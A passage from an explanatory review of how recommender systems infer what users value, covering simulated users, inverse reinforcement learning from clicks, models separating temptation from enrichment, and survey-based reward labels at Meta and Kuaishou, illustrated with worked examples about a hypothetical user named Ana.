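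The chocolate and kale scenario has a more specific weakness for studying what users value. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) describes a similar model, in which hidden satisfaction matters because satisfied users engage more, so what is good for users is also good for long-term engagement. Such a simulator can expose a reward model that is too short-sighted, but not one that increases long-term use at users' expense.

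*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) separates choice from value more clearly. Each item has a true utility for each user, and users know on average 98% of it in advance. The known utility of each item is multiplied by a factor that shrinks down the list, and users choose the item with the highest result. An item in tenth place needs more than six times the known utility of the item in first place to be chosen over it, so most of the gap between choice and value comes from the order of the list. The simulation has 100 users and 1,000 time steps, and includes an "ideal" recommender that ranks items by true utility. *T-RECS* (2021), a general simulation tool, reproduces this distinction between true and known utility.

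This design would let researchers test whether a reward model fitted to choices recovers utility. But in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, every user consumes exactly one item per step, so nobody can spend too long on the app. Besbes and colleagues' mathematical model lets users do something else instead of consuming an item. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) comes closest to Ana's filler problem. It gives each item one value for how much it enriches a user and another for how much it tempts them. A simulator could generate choices from both values, and researchers could then check whether the learned reward matches enrichment alone.

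### Language models as simulated users

Many researchers now use large language models to simulate users. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), the model reads a page of recommended films, games or books and can click on one for a longer description. Developers usually build each simulated user's profile from a real person's history and add a memory of earlier interactions, according to *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026).

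These simulated users can react to things that no one programmed, but they have no explicit reward function. Researchers can give the model a profile saying that it likes westerns and gives up easily, but the model may not follow it. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that a trait meant to control only how long a simulated user browses also affected what the user seemed to like, and distorted the satisfaction scores. If researchers treated the profile as the true reward, they might blame a reward model for the simulator's mistake.

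Several tests now compare simulated users with real ones. *UserArena* (2026) tests simulated shoppers at five levels. The lower levels check whether the output is readable and whether the simulator makes the same next decision as a real shopper in the same situation. The higher levels let sessions run freely and compare whole trajectories, groups of users with different habits, and how sessions end. The higher levels matter because errors accumulate. A simulator that gets each decision right 95% of the time, independently, has only a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

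Much of the evidence so far is unfavourable to simulated users. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) reviews studies that found them too agreeable, and argues that researchers should compare them with real purchase decisions instead of with people playing a role. It also notes that in one common test of AI agents, the simulated user can't decline the goal. That may be acceptable for testing a booking assistant, but testing a recommender requires simulated users who can get bored and leave. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites findings that tests with simulated users gave poor estimates of how well AI assistants perform with real people, and obscured differences between demographic groups.

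Chen and colleagues, who work on advertising at Tencent, want their simulator to write out the user's reasoning as well as predict actions. Logs don't contain the real reasoning, so a stronger language model supplies examples. When that model predicts the wrong action, the researchers tell it what the user did and ask for a new explanation. These explanations may help to predict clicks, but they are plausible stories written after the fact. The model could write that Ana closed the app because she was bored just as readily as that she had gone to do her exercises.

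### How much does success in a simulator prove?

The main objection to all these experiments is that a method that works on simulated users may not work on real users who behave differently. The problem is worse when the simulator and the reward model are fitted to the same logs. Suppose 30% of users leave after the knee video and 10% after a football clip. The simulator will reproduce this difference, and a reward model that treats leaving as a bad sign will score the football clip higher. The two will agree perfectly, even if most of the people who left after the knee video did so to exercise.

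Some researchers use separate models for training and testing. In the KuaiRand environment that *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) describes, one set of models generates clicks while the recommender trains, and a different model scores the result. This makes it harder for a recommender to score well by exploiting one model's quirks, but none of these models can recover information missing from the logs. The paper therefore describes its scores as performance in a simulated environment, not as observed engagement.

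A better defence is to check the simulator against live data. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) trained simulated users on YouTube Music sessions in which people chose artists they liked. The simulated sessions closely matched the real distribution of session lengths and came reasonably close on the number of artists chosen. But the data came from the policy already in use, so the simulator may still be wrong about how users would behave under a new policy, which is what engineers want to test. Even a simulator that matched every click would not measure users' utility.

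*Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) argues for simulation but concedes that accurate simulation is "obviously fraught". *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) questions whether simulated users need to be very realistic to be informative. For reward models, the best argument for simulation is that failures are informative even when successes aren't. If a method can't recover a reward from labels that satisfy all its assumptions, there is no reason to trust it with Ana. In the gambles on Knox and colleagues' grids, for example, the program did compare segments by their summed rewards, and the model that assumed this still chose wrongly.

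This argument is sound, but it applies only when a method fails under its own assumptions and researchers have ruled out too little data or a poor optimiser. If a method fails when an assumption is broken, the result matters to the extent that real users break that assumption in the same way. Users do want different things, for example, so failing on a simulated population with varied preferences would count heavily against a method that pools users' comparisons. Neither Knox and colleagues nor Carroll and colleagues ran that test, since each of Knox and colleagues' grids had a single reward and Carroll and colleagues' users all started with similar tastes. The usual simulators may not help much with it. *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (2021) warns that platforms built for reinforcement learning are typically poorly suited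 to modelling varied populations.

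## Does what users do reveal what they value?

Nobody can write down a real user's true reward, but platforms have detailed records of what users choose. Inverse reinforcement learning, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, starts with these choices and looks for a reward that would explain them. If Ana watches exercise videos to the end and skips football, the method infers that exercise videos are worth more to her.

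Inferring people's reward from their behaviour requires no labellers or surveys, but it assumes that people act, at least roughly, to maximise that reward. *MTRec* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies this assumption to the users of recommender systems. Earlier researchers had used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward behind an expert recommender's choices, whereas Zhao and colleagues treat the user as the decision-maker.

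### How MTRec turns clicks into rewards

The method is meant to correct for misleading clicks. For example, someone may click a news article because of its headline and then feel uncomfortable after reading it. Zhao and colleagues call the private feeling that follows each action a "mental reward". They assume this feeling influences what the user does next, and that users maximise their total mental reward over time.

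The user's decision process has the same parts as the recommender's. The state is the user's history plus the item now on display. The action is a positive or negative response, such as a click or a skip. The next state is the history with that response added, plus another item.

A neural network learns Q(s, a), the total reward that the user expects from response a in state s and everything after it. The chance of each response grows exponentially with its Q-value:

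P(click) = exp(Q(click)) / (exp(Q(click)) + exp(Q(skip)))

Training looks for Q-values that make the recorded responses likely while keeping the implied rewards small. The researchers then find the reward for a single response by subtracting the value of what comes next:

reward = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

V(s′) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the possible responses in the next state, averaged over the next states in the data.

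Suppose Ana clicks on each of two headlines 73% of the time. If skipping either has a Q-value of 1, clicking must have a Q-value of 2. The first headline leads to a good article, after which the rest of her session is worth 2. The second is clickbait that irritates her, and the rest of her session is worth 1. With γ at 0.9, the reward for clicking is 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2 for the good article and 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 for the clickbait.

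The clickbait gets the higher reward, the opposite of what the method is meant to do. The calculation assumes that Ana knew the clickbait would spoil her session, so she must have clicked because the article itself was worth it. If she was fooled, this assumption leads the method to count her disappointment as evidence that she enjoyed the article.

The clicks also leave much of the reward undetermined. Adding the same number to both Q-values in a state changes the rewards but not the chance of a click. The preference for small rewards then determines which of the many functions that fit is selected, and Zhao and colleagues chose that preference to make training easier, not because of anything known about users.

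MTRec learns a distribution of Q-values because a user can feel differently about the same action on different days. Ana might love a football clip after her team wins and hate it after a defeat. The network estimates ten values for each response, spread across the range of likely outcomes. But the formula for the final reward uses only their average, so the recommender gets no information about how much Ana's feelings vary.

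The recommender trains to predict clicks as usual, but with an extra term in its loss. This term raises an item's score if the inferred reward is higher for clicking than for skipping, and lowers it otherwise.

### What MTRec's tests measured

The researchers first added MTRec to eight existing recommenders, using Amazon data on books and electronics. The task was to predict whether a user would review a product. AUC rose in all 16 comparisons, by 0.0003 to 0.0146. Scores from normalised capped importance sampling, the method used to test PrefRec, rose much more. For the recommender DIN, they rose from 0.60 to 0.87 on electronics and from 2.13 to 3.22 on books. A simpler version that learned single Q-values instead of distributions already reached 0.82 and 3.17.

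AUC measures how well a recommender predicts behaviour, and the other score is high when a recommender is likely to follow long user histories, so neither measures satisfaction.

The researchers next tested the inferred rewards on the simulated shoppers of Virtual Taobao. Adding these rewards raised the average click rate from 0.5435 to 0.678 for recommenders trained with PPO, and from 0.7055 to 0.909 for those trained with SAC, another general-purpose algorithm. However, the researchers had inferred the rewards from 100,000 simulated sessions selected for click rates above 0.5, so the rewards should produce more clicks. The simulator imitates what shoppers do, so it contains no hidden satisfaction that the rewards could have matched.

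Zhao and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users. Average viewing time was about 7% higher than with a recommender trained only to predict clicks.

They concede that it is "almost impossible" to evaluate the mental rewards directly, because nobody has the true values, so they offer two indirect signs. The inferred rewards fell over the first ten steps of users' histories, as they would if people grew tired. Many of the users' actions also had low inferred rewards, which the researchers interpret as a mismatch between actions and real preferences. This second sign is weak. High rewards for all the actions would have fitted the premise that users maximise their rewards, while low rewards could mean that users made mistakes, that they accepted a poor item for the sake of later ones, or that the model fitted badly.

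The extra viewing time shows that MTRec changed behaviour on a real service, but viewing time is a form of engagement, which MTRec was meant to look beyond. As with PrefRec's levels, a rise could reflect delight or compulsion. The comparison was also easy, because YouTube's move away from clicks alone had already shown that a recommender trained only on clicks can be improved. A recommender trained directly on viewing time might have gained 7% without inferring anyone's feelings.

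Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that anyone who thinks engagement and value are different can't validate a measure of value just by reporting engagement.

### When a longer session is worth less

What users do may not reveal what they value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take them away.

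Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 2 thinks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. System 1 acts on impulse. If a video appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next one before system 2 can decide whether to stop. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of a video while system 2 still wants to watch.
- W is what the user could gain by doing something else for the same time.
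- q is the chance, after each video, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that a video appeals to system 1, which the researchers call "moreishness".

On average, system 2 wants 1/(1 − q) videos and gains v − W from each. System 1 then keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p) videos, which are worth nothing and cost W each. This gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

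If the value would be negative, system 2 never opens the app. The table applies these formulas to five feeds that Ana might see, with W set to 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Videos watched | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More that she wants to see | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 2 | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
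| Padded | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

Ana watches eight videos on each of the second and third feeds, but the second is worth four times as much to her. A platform that sees only the length of her sessions can't tell these feeds apart. Inverse reinforcement learning would have trouble too. Ana could have stopped after five videos on the moreish feed but didn't, so the method would infer that she valued the other three.

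The fourth feed illustrates a result that Kleinberg and colleagues prove for this kind of content. If a platform can change only the moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. If the feed were any more moreish, Ana would delete the app, even though every earlier change had seemed to please her.

The padded feed fails even when system 1 plays no part. It might split the knee exercises into ten short instalments when a single video would do. Ana wants to see all the exercises, so she watches for longer and gets less out of it.

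Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping videos may also be better. Suppose v rises from 2 to 3 as p rises from 0 to 1, with q still at 0.8. The value to Ana then peaks at about 6.5, when p is about 0.55. Engagement can also be a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. For example, suppose p is never above 0.05, v is always within 0.05 of 2, and Ana would watch five videos on the feed that is best for her. Maximising engagement then reduces the value she gets by at most about 0.6, out of roughly 5.

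### Users who are still learning their tastes

Even someone who never acts on impulse may not yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tries several film genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would treat the early experiments as evidence of what the person likes.

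The researchers ask what an observer could learn from such a person's choices alone. They first consider a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. If the observer assumes that the learner's latest choice is the favourite and bases recommendations on it, those recommendations lose hardly more than the learner's own experiments did.

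But no method is guaranteed to recover the whole reward from this kind of learner. If Ana settles on thrillers early, her history may look the same whether she likes documentaries almost as much or can't stand them. The difference matters only once the platform runs out of good thrillers and has to recommend something else.

The second kind of learner keeps making mistakes, but in a regular way. The odds of each choice grow exponentially with the learner's estimate of its reward, and the estimates improve over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover this learner's rewards from how often it chooses each option, provided the observer knows how consistently the learner chooses and fixes the sum of the rewards in advance. As with the Bradley–Terry model, the observer can infer from the mistakes how far apart the options' rewards are.

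In both cases, the learner finds out the true reward of each choice immediately. This assumption is reasonable for thrillers, since Ana knows by the end whether she was bored. It is much less reasonable for long-term utility, because her knee may take months to improve. She also can't learn to like documentaries if the feed never shows her one.

People may nevertheless know more about their tastes than their histories suggest. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that users of the film site MovieLens were better than recommender systems at predicting their own ratings of films they had not yet seen.

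### Users who steer the algorithm

Other users know what they like but hide it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with 750 people and a music player they had built. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned people's tastes. Those told that it mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time.

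To test whether participants were just doing what they thought the researchers wanted, Cen and colleagues told only half of them that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. That half behaved differently from the others on almost every measure, which suggests that people were trying to get better recommendations.

In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did this kind of thing on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

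Some users skip items they like in order to shape later recommendations, and a system that treats each skip as a dislike will get their preferences wrong. In principle, inverse reinforcement learning can do better because it can account for this trade-off, but it needs an accurate model of what users expect the algorithm to do. Suppose Ana likes a gossip clip but skips it because she wrongly believes that finishing it will fill her feed with gossip. A model built on the assumption that she understands the algorithm will infer that she dislikes the clip. Behaviour recorded under one recommender may also be a poor guide to behaviour under another, because users will adapt to the new one.

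Steering a recommender is harder for users who also have an impulsive side. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models such users. The deliberate system 2 decides whether to start on an item, and the impulsive system 1 decides how long to continue. One example is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting.

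Suppose this person listens to ten songs in a row whenever they start on the singer, but only four when they start on calm music. An algorithm that maximises listening will recommend the singer unless the person refuses more than 60% of the time, since 40% of ten is four. Each refusal means missing songs they would have enjoyed. Shirali proves that steering the algorithm this way is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The rest end up serving the algorithm's objective. Users may need to look far ahead, but a small, deliberate effort, such as an extra click to show disapproval, can greatly reduce the foresight required.

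### Trusting one signal

Twitter had a button of roughly this kind, "See less often", which users could click on a tweet. Milli and colleagues built a measure of value around it and applied the measure to data from millions of users. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and assume that users almost never value a tweet on which they click the button. This assumption makes it possible to estimate how users' other behavior relates to value, so the model can use all of someone's reactions to a tweet to estimate the probability that they value it.

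The model worked out for itself that a retweet is stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply stronger than a click. It can also draw conclusions from combinations of actions, which a weighted sum like X's can't do. The method depends on three assumptions about the button:

- Whatever else a user has done with a tweet, whether they value it affects their chance of clicking the button.
- Clicking the button doesn't influence the user's other actions, which is plausible because it is usually the last thing they do with a tweet.
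- Once a user has clicked the button, the actions that led up to it provide no further information about whether they valued the tweet.

If users act strategically, a click on "See less often" may not mean they didn't value the tweet. Someone who enjoys celebrity gossip but doesn't want a feed full of it might click the button on a tweet they liked.

To estimate how users treat tweets they value, the researchers compare tweets chosen at random with tweets chosen by the algorithm. They also have to set by hand the share of each group that users value. Suppose users click on 8% of the random tweets and 10% of the algorithm's.

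| Assumed share valued: random tweets | Assumed share valued: algorithm's tweets | Click rate if valued | Click rate if not valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 14% | 4% |
| 30% | 70% | 11.5% | 6.5% |

In the first row, users click on valued tweets 3.5 times as often as on others, but in the second, only about 1.8 times as often. Both rows use the same data, so how strongly a click suggests that a user values a tweet depends partly on the engineers' guess.

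Milli and colleagues call this step a heuristic and warn that it can go wrong if the old algorithm was trained to get clicks, because the tweets it picks may then attract more clicks for reasons that have nothing to do with value. The method also estimates only whether a user values something, not how much, as Besbes and colleagues point out.

### What return visits add

In the two-system model, system 1 can prolong a session, but only system 2 decides whether to open the app. Return visits should therefore reveal something that session length doesn't. According to *Recommendation and Temptation*, Agarwal and colleagues' *System-2 Recommenders* builds on this idea by using the probability that a user returns as a proxy for long-term satisfaction.

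The feeds in the earlier table show why this might work. Suppose people differ in how much they could gain elsewhere, with W spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.

| Feed | Videos per session | Share of people who open the app | Videos per person, including those who stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| More that people want to see | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| Moreish | 8 | 50% | 4 |

Sessions on the last two feeds are the same length, but half the population avoids the moreish one. Everyone with W above 1.25 would lose more from its extra videos than they would gain from the ones they want.

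*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user's rate of return as changing gradually. After each item, the rate rises if the item was useful enough to outweigh a natural decline, and falls if it wasn't. The model also includes an interest level that falls with heavy use. A drop in visits could therefore mean that the recommendations were poor or that the user has had enough for now.

Return visits are good evidence only if people return deliberately and know what to expect. Ana may open the app out of habit whenever she gets on the tram, or because a friend sends her a clip, which Kleinberg and colleagues model as use that bypasses a decision by system 2. Return visits can also understate value. If the exercises cure her knee, she may have no reason to come back, and the most useful video she ever saw will look like a failure.

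Kleinberg and colleagues suggest also looking at how users respond to breaks and autoplay. If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, system 1 was probably keeping them there. If autoplay increases the viewing of gossip far more than that of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. But these conclusions depend on the designer being right about what breaks and autoplay do to people, which the data alone can't confirm.

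### Separating enrichment from temptation

*Recommendation and Temptation* combines choices with ratings to estimate each item's enrichment, u, and its temptation, or immediate appeal, v. Choices and ratings both depend on a mixture of the two:

choice score = λ_C × u + (1 − λ_C) × v

rating score = λ_F × u + (1 − λ_F) × v

The main assumption is that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item (λ_F) than when they choose it (λ_C), because rating usually involves more reflection. Suppose Ana gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 when choosing and 0.75 when rating.

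| Video | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee exercises | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Gossip | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

If engineers knew the weights and both scores, they could solve the two equations for enrichment and temptation. But they have to estimate the weights too. If they assumed that ratings reflect only enrichment, they would put the enrichment of the two videos at 6.5 and 3.5, underestimating the difference by half. And if people gave more weight to temptation when rating, perhaps because they rate in the excitement of the moment, the engineers would mistake temptation for enrichment and recommend the gossip.

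Knowing both quantities is useful because people don't always watch what is good for them. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from a DVD rental service and sent it back four months later, unwatched. The recommender therefore maximises the enrichment that the user can be expected to get, including from whatever they do if they turn the recommendation down:

P(user accepts) × enrichment of the item + P(user declines) × average enrichment of the alternative

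Suppose Ana has a 30% chance of accepting the knee video and an 80% chance of accepting a popular science clip with an enrichment of 5. If she would otherwise be gambling online, which has an enrichment of 1, the knee video scores 3.1 and the clip 4.2, so the system should recommend the clip. If she would otherwise be studying, which has an enrichment of 6, the scores are 6.6 and 5.2. The system should then recommend the knee video, mainly because she will probably decline it and study instead.

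The platform therefore has to know how enriching people's alternatives are, which the researchers propose to find out with short surveys. They also assume that the appeal of those alternatives is normally distributed and unrelated to how enriching they are. The second assumption seems doubtful, since gambling and studying differ in both how appealing and how enriching they are.

In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the method provided more enrichment than recommending by choices, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone, even when it had to estimate the unknown quantities. But the simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes. A second test used real film ratings from MovieLens, which doesn't record what people chose from a list of recommendations, so the researchers reconstructed those choices from the times of the ratings. They also assumed that the ratings reflected only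 enrichment. They then fitted their model to the result and treated the fitted values as the truth about the simulated viewers. The test therefore couldn't show whether real viewers choose as the model describes.

### Doing well without measuring utility

All these methods try to estimate value. Besbes and colleagues show that a recommender can sometimes increase value without measuring it, by trying niche items first.

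Their model has popular items, which everyone likes moderately, and niche items, which a few people love. Suppose 1% of users value niche items at 99 and the rest value them at −1, so the average is zero. A recommender that maximises engagement always shows two popular items. The alternative policy starts with one popular and one niche item. After each choice, it updates its estimate of how likely the user is to love niche items, and it switches to showing only popular items if that estimate falls below its starting value.

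With these numbers, the trial can end at the first refusal, because users who love niche items choose them practically every time, while the others choose them about 9% of the time. The trial is therefore short for the other 99% of users, who lose very little. The 1% who love niche items gain 99 each time they choose one, which adds about 1 to the average utility of the whole population.

The cost depends on how much the platform cares about the future, which the discount factor represents.

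| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

Besbes and colleagues also tested a simpler policy that doesn't require knowing in advance how tastes are distributed. It shows a mixture of item types for a fixed number of rounds, then shows only the type the user chose more often. When only a few people valued niche items highly, this policy also produced much more utility with very little loss of engagement.

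The policy works without measuring utility because the model assumes that people always choose the option with the highest utility for them. It corrects a recommender that never offers some users what they would love, but it doesn't correct one that gives users what they can't resist. The researchers leave inconsistent preferences to future work. If Ana kept choosing the niche item because she couldn't resist it, and later regretted it, the policy would treat her choices as evidence that she loved it and keep showing it to her.

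## Can survey answers serve as the true reward?

A platform can ask Ana what she values instead of inferring it from what she does. Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), from Renmin University and the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, give two reasons to trust questionnaires more than likes. People can express dissatisfaction as well as satisfaction in a questionnaire, and one person's answer doesn't influence another's.

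Survey answers are by definition the true reward if the target is reported satisfaction, at least for the people who gave them and the question they answered. The reward model then has to predict how everyone else would have answered. If the target is long-term utility, survey answers are only a proxy, and someone has to show that they track what users would say on reflection months later.

### From an answer to a label

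Engineers have to decide how to count each survey answer. Suppose Ana finds a football clip neither good nor bad and says so. At TikTok, Yu, Wen and colleagues (*USM*, 2024) trained a model to predict the answer "I don't like it" and grouped all other answers together, so Ana's indifference would count the same as delight. At Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (*Retentive Relevance*, 2026) dropped the middle answers on a five-point scale because including them made the model worse at telling positive answers from negative ones. Their model therefore has to score videos that leave people indifferent without having learned from any indifferent answers.

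*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes EASQ, Kuaishou's method for turning survey answers into comparisons. Kuaishou's engineers ask users whether they are satisfied with a video, then pair videos that received better answers with videos that received worse ones. They fit a satisfaction score to these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, so users don't have to compare videos directly. But if a pair combines answers from two users, the engineers are assuming that both mean the same thing by "satisfied".

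Yes-or-no labels also don't record how strongly people feel, so, like pooled comparisons, they can rank a video that many people mildly like above one that fewer people love.

### Meta's interest survey

In January 2026, Meta described a survey model for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Every day, Meta asks users in randomly chosen viewing sessions to rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. The engineers weight the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse, reduce them to yes or no, and train a small model to predict them. They compared this model with the rules Meta had previously used to guess people's interests.

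| | Earlier rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of predicted matches that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of confirmed matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy: share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the videos matched users' interests. Out of 1,000 videos, the earlier rules would pick about 370, including 180 real matches, while the new model would pick about 410, including 260 real matches. Someone who assumed that no video matched would be right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules. The new model's accuracy of 71.5% is clearly better than that, but more than a third of its predicted matches are still wrong.

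The model's inputs include the ranking system's existing predictions of user behaviour. In effect, Meta uses survey answers to learn how to combine these predictions, whereas X's engineers set the weights themselves. If a gossip clip and the knee video have the same predicted clicks, likes and watch time, the model can score them differently only by using its other inputs about the user and the content.

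In a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. The ratings are good evidence that a recommender can improve the survey answers its reward model predicts. Whether this improves users' lives depends on what the survey question measures.

### What makes a survey question valid?

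Researchers call a measure valid if it measures what they intend it to. To check this, they test whether it agrees with related measures, is distinct from measures of other things, and predicts later outcomes. Bakhshi and colleagues ran all three checks on a new survey question, Retentive Relevance, which asks people how likely they are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they just saw. They collected answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025, and ran separate surveys with two established questions for comparison. The last two columns of the table show how Ana might answer.

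| Question | Answers collected | Ana on the knee video | Ana on a gossip clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely are you to return for more like this? | 63,708 | Unlikely | Very likely |
| How well does it match your interests? | 58,872 | A great deal | A little |
| Was it worth your time? | 76,263 | Mostly | Barely |

To measure agreement, the researchers averaged each user's answers within each type of content and correlated the averages. The new question had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest, which suggests that the questions measure related things. A correlation above 0.85 would have suggested that the new question was redundant. For learning, motivation and do-it-yourself videos, the new question correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69) than with interest (0.55), but for celebrities, technology and fashion, it correlated more strongly with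 interest (0.65) than with "worth your time" (0.51).

The answers had little statistical overlap with likes, watch time and other engagement. Bakhshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the answers contain new information, but random answers would overlap even less. Low overlap therefore supports using the question only if the answers also predict something.

The researchers therefore tried to predict whether each user would come back the next day. They started with a model that used behaviour, including engagement over the previous 28 days, and information about the user and the content. Then they added one survey answer at a time. The table gives the AUC of each version.

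| Information used | All users | Users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Plus interest match | 0.838 | 0.635 |
| Plus "worth your time" | 0.828 | 0.632 |

Only the new question made a statistically significant difference. But whether Ana returns tomorrow depends on much more than one video. If she opens the app every day, she might answer "very likely" about almost anything, and her answer would then predict her return, but we would learn little from it about the video. The behavioural data account for some of this habit, but they do so least for users with little history, and the AUC rose most for those users. A better test would compare answers from the same person about different videos.

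In Meta's results, the interest question did not significantly improve predictions of who would return, but Meta reports that retention rose when it used almost the same question to rank Reels. A recommender needs to find videos that bring people back, which is a different task from predicting who will return.

### Is an intention to return good for the user?

Ana's answers in the table are all honest. She doesn't expect to return for more knee videos because one set of exercises is enough. She expects to return for gossip because she knows she won't be able to resist it. The new question asks her to forecast her behaviour, not to say whether she would be glad of it. Even a perfectly accurate forecast would therefore reflect temptation, as clicks do.

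Intending to return can still be a sign of value, since people often come back to things that do them good. But the platform also wants users to return, and Bakhshi and colleagues judged the three questions by how well they predicted that intention. "Worth your time" added nothing to the prediction. On an app that people open out of habit, one would expect that result even if "worth your time" were the best guide to what users value.

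To use the answers in ranking, the researchers trained a model to predict the probability p that a user would give a positive answer about a video. If p is above 0.76, the video's score gets a fixed bonus. If p is below 0.38, the score falls by an amount proportional to 0.38 − p. Otherwise, the score stays the same. The researchers set the upper threshold so that about 80% of the predictions above it would be right. They set the lower one so that about 60% of the predictions below it would be right, which means that about 40% of demotions are mistakes by the survey's standard.

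In a 14-day live experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004% to 0.056%. Likes rose by 0.169% and skips fell by 0.188%. Complaints fell by much more, with reports of content down 1.36% and clicks on "not interested" down 2.6%. Fewer complaints are better evidence of a benefit to users than a few more sessions, because people rarely complain about videos they are glad to have seen. But Bakhshi and colleagues don't report whether users' answers to the survey question improved, and they acknowledge that their evidence, which covers next-day returns and a two-week experiment, doesn't establish longer-run value for users.

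### Learning from fewer than one view in 10,000

To avoid annoying people, Kuaishou shows its questionnaire on only about 0.5% of video views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of the questionnaires, which gives fewer than one response per 10,000 views. Someone who watches 100 videos a day would respond less than once in 100 days on average, so the company can almost never compare several recent answers from the same person.

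Such rare labels have little effect on a network that also trains on billions of clicks. EASQ therefore gives them their own pathway:

1. The main network turns information about the user and the video into a list of numbers, and a small add-on network computes a correction to it.
2. Both the ranking score and the satisfaction score use the corrected numbers. But only behavioural data can change the main network at this stage, and only survey answers can change the add-on.
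3. When a survey answer shows that one video was better than another, a further loss pushes the main network to rank the better one higher. The engineers adapted this step from direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The main network's ranking score determines what users see. In tests on logged data, removing the add-on hurt the results more than removing either of the other special components.

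The engineers then ran a seven-day live test in two parts of the app, with about 5% of traffic.

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.042% | +0.043% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos viewed | +0.634% | +0.840% |
| Shares | +2.177% | +2.052% |

Survey answers improved in both settings, which suggests that even very rare labels can steer a large recommender. The engineers also interpret the longer use as sustained value for users, not a short-term gain. But a week is too short to show that, and people also watch longer when a feed is harder to stop watching.

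### Can a survey that agrees with behaviour correct it?

Kuaishou's engineers tested whether their questionnaire was valid by comparing the answers with users' behaviour. Users had engaged more than their own average with videos they said satisfied them, and less with videos they said dissatisfied them. But the engineers wanted the questionnaire because they considered behaviour a noisy and biased guide to satisfaction, so it seems odd to use behaviour to validate the answers.

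The check is not worthless. Suppose Ana and other users give 100 answers that divide as follows:

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged more than usual | 45 | 15 |
| Engaged less than usual | 5 | 35 |

The answers agree with behaviour in 80 cases, so the survey would pass the check. It could still correct behaviour in the other 20, including the 15 where people engaged with something that left them dissatisfied. A complete lack of agreement might suggest that people were tapping at random. But the check can't show that the survey is right in the 20 cases where the answers and behaviour disagree, which are the ones that matter. People may have pressed the wrong button or been in a bad mood.

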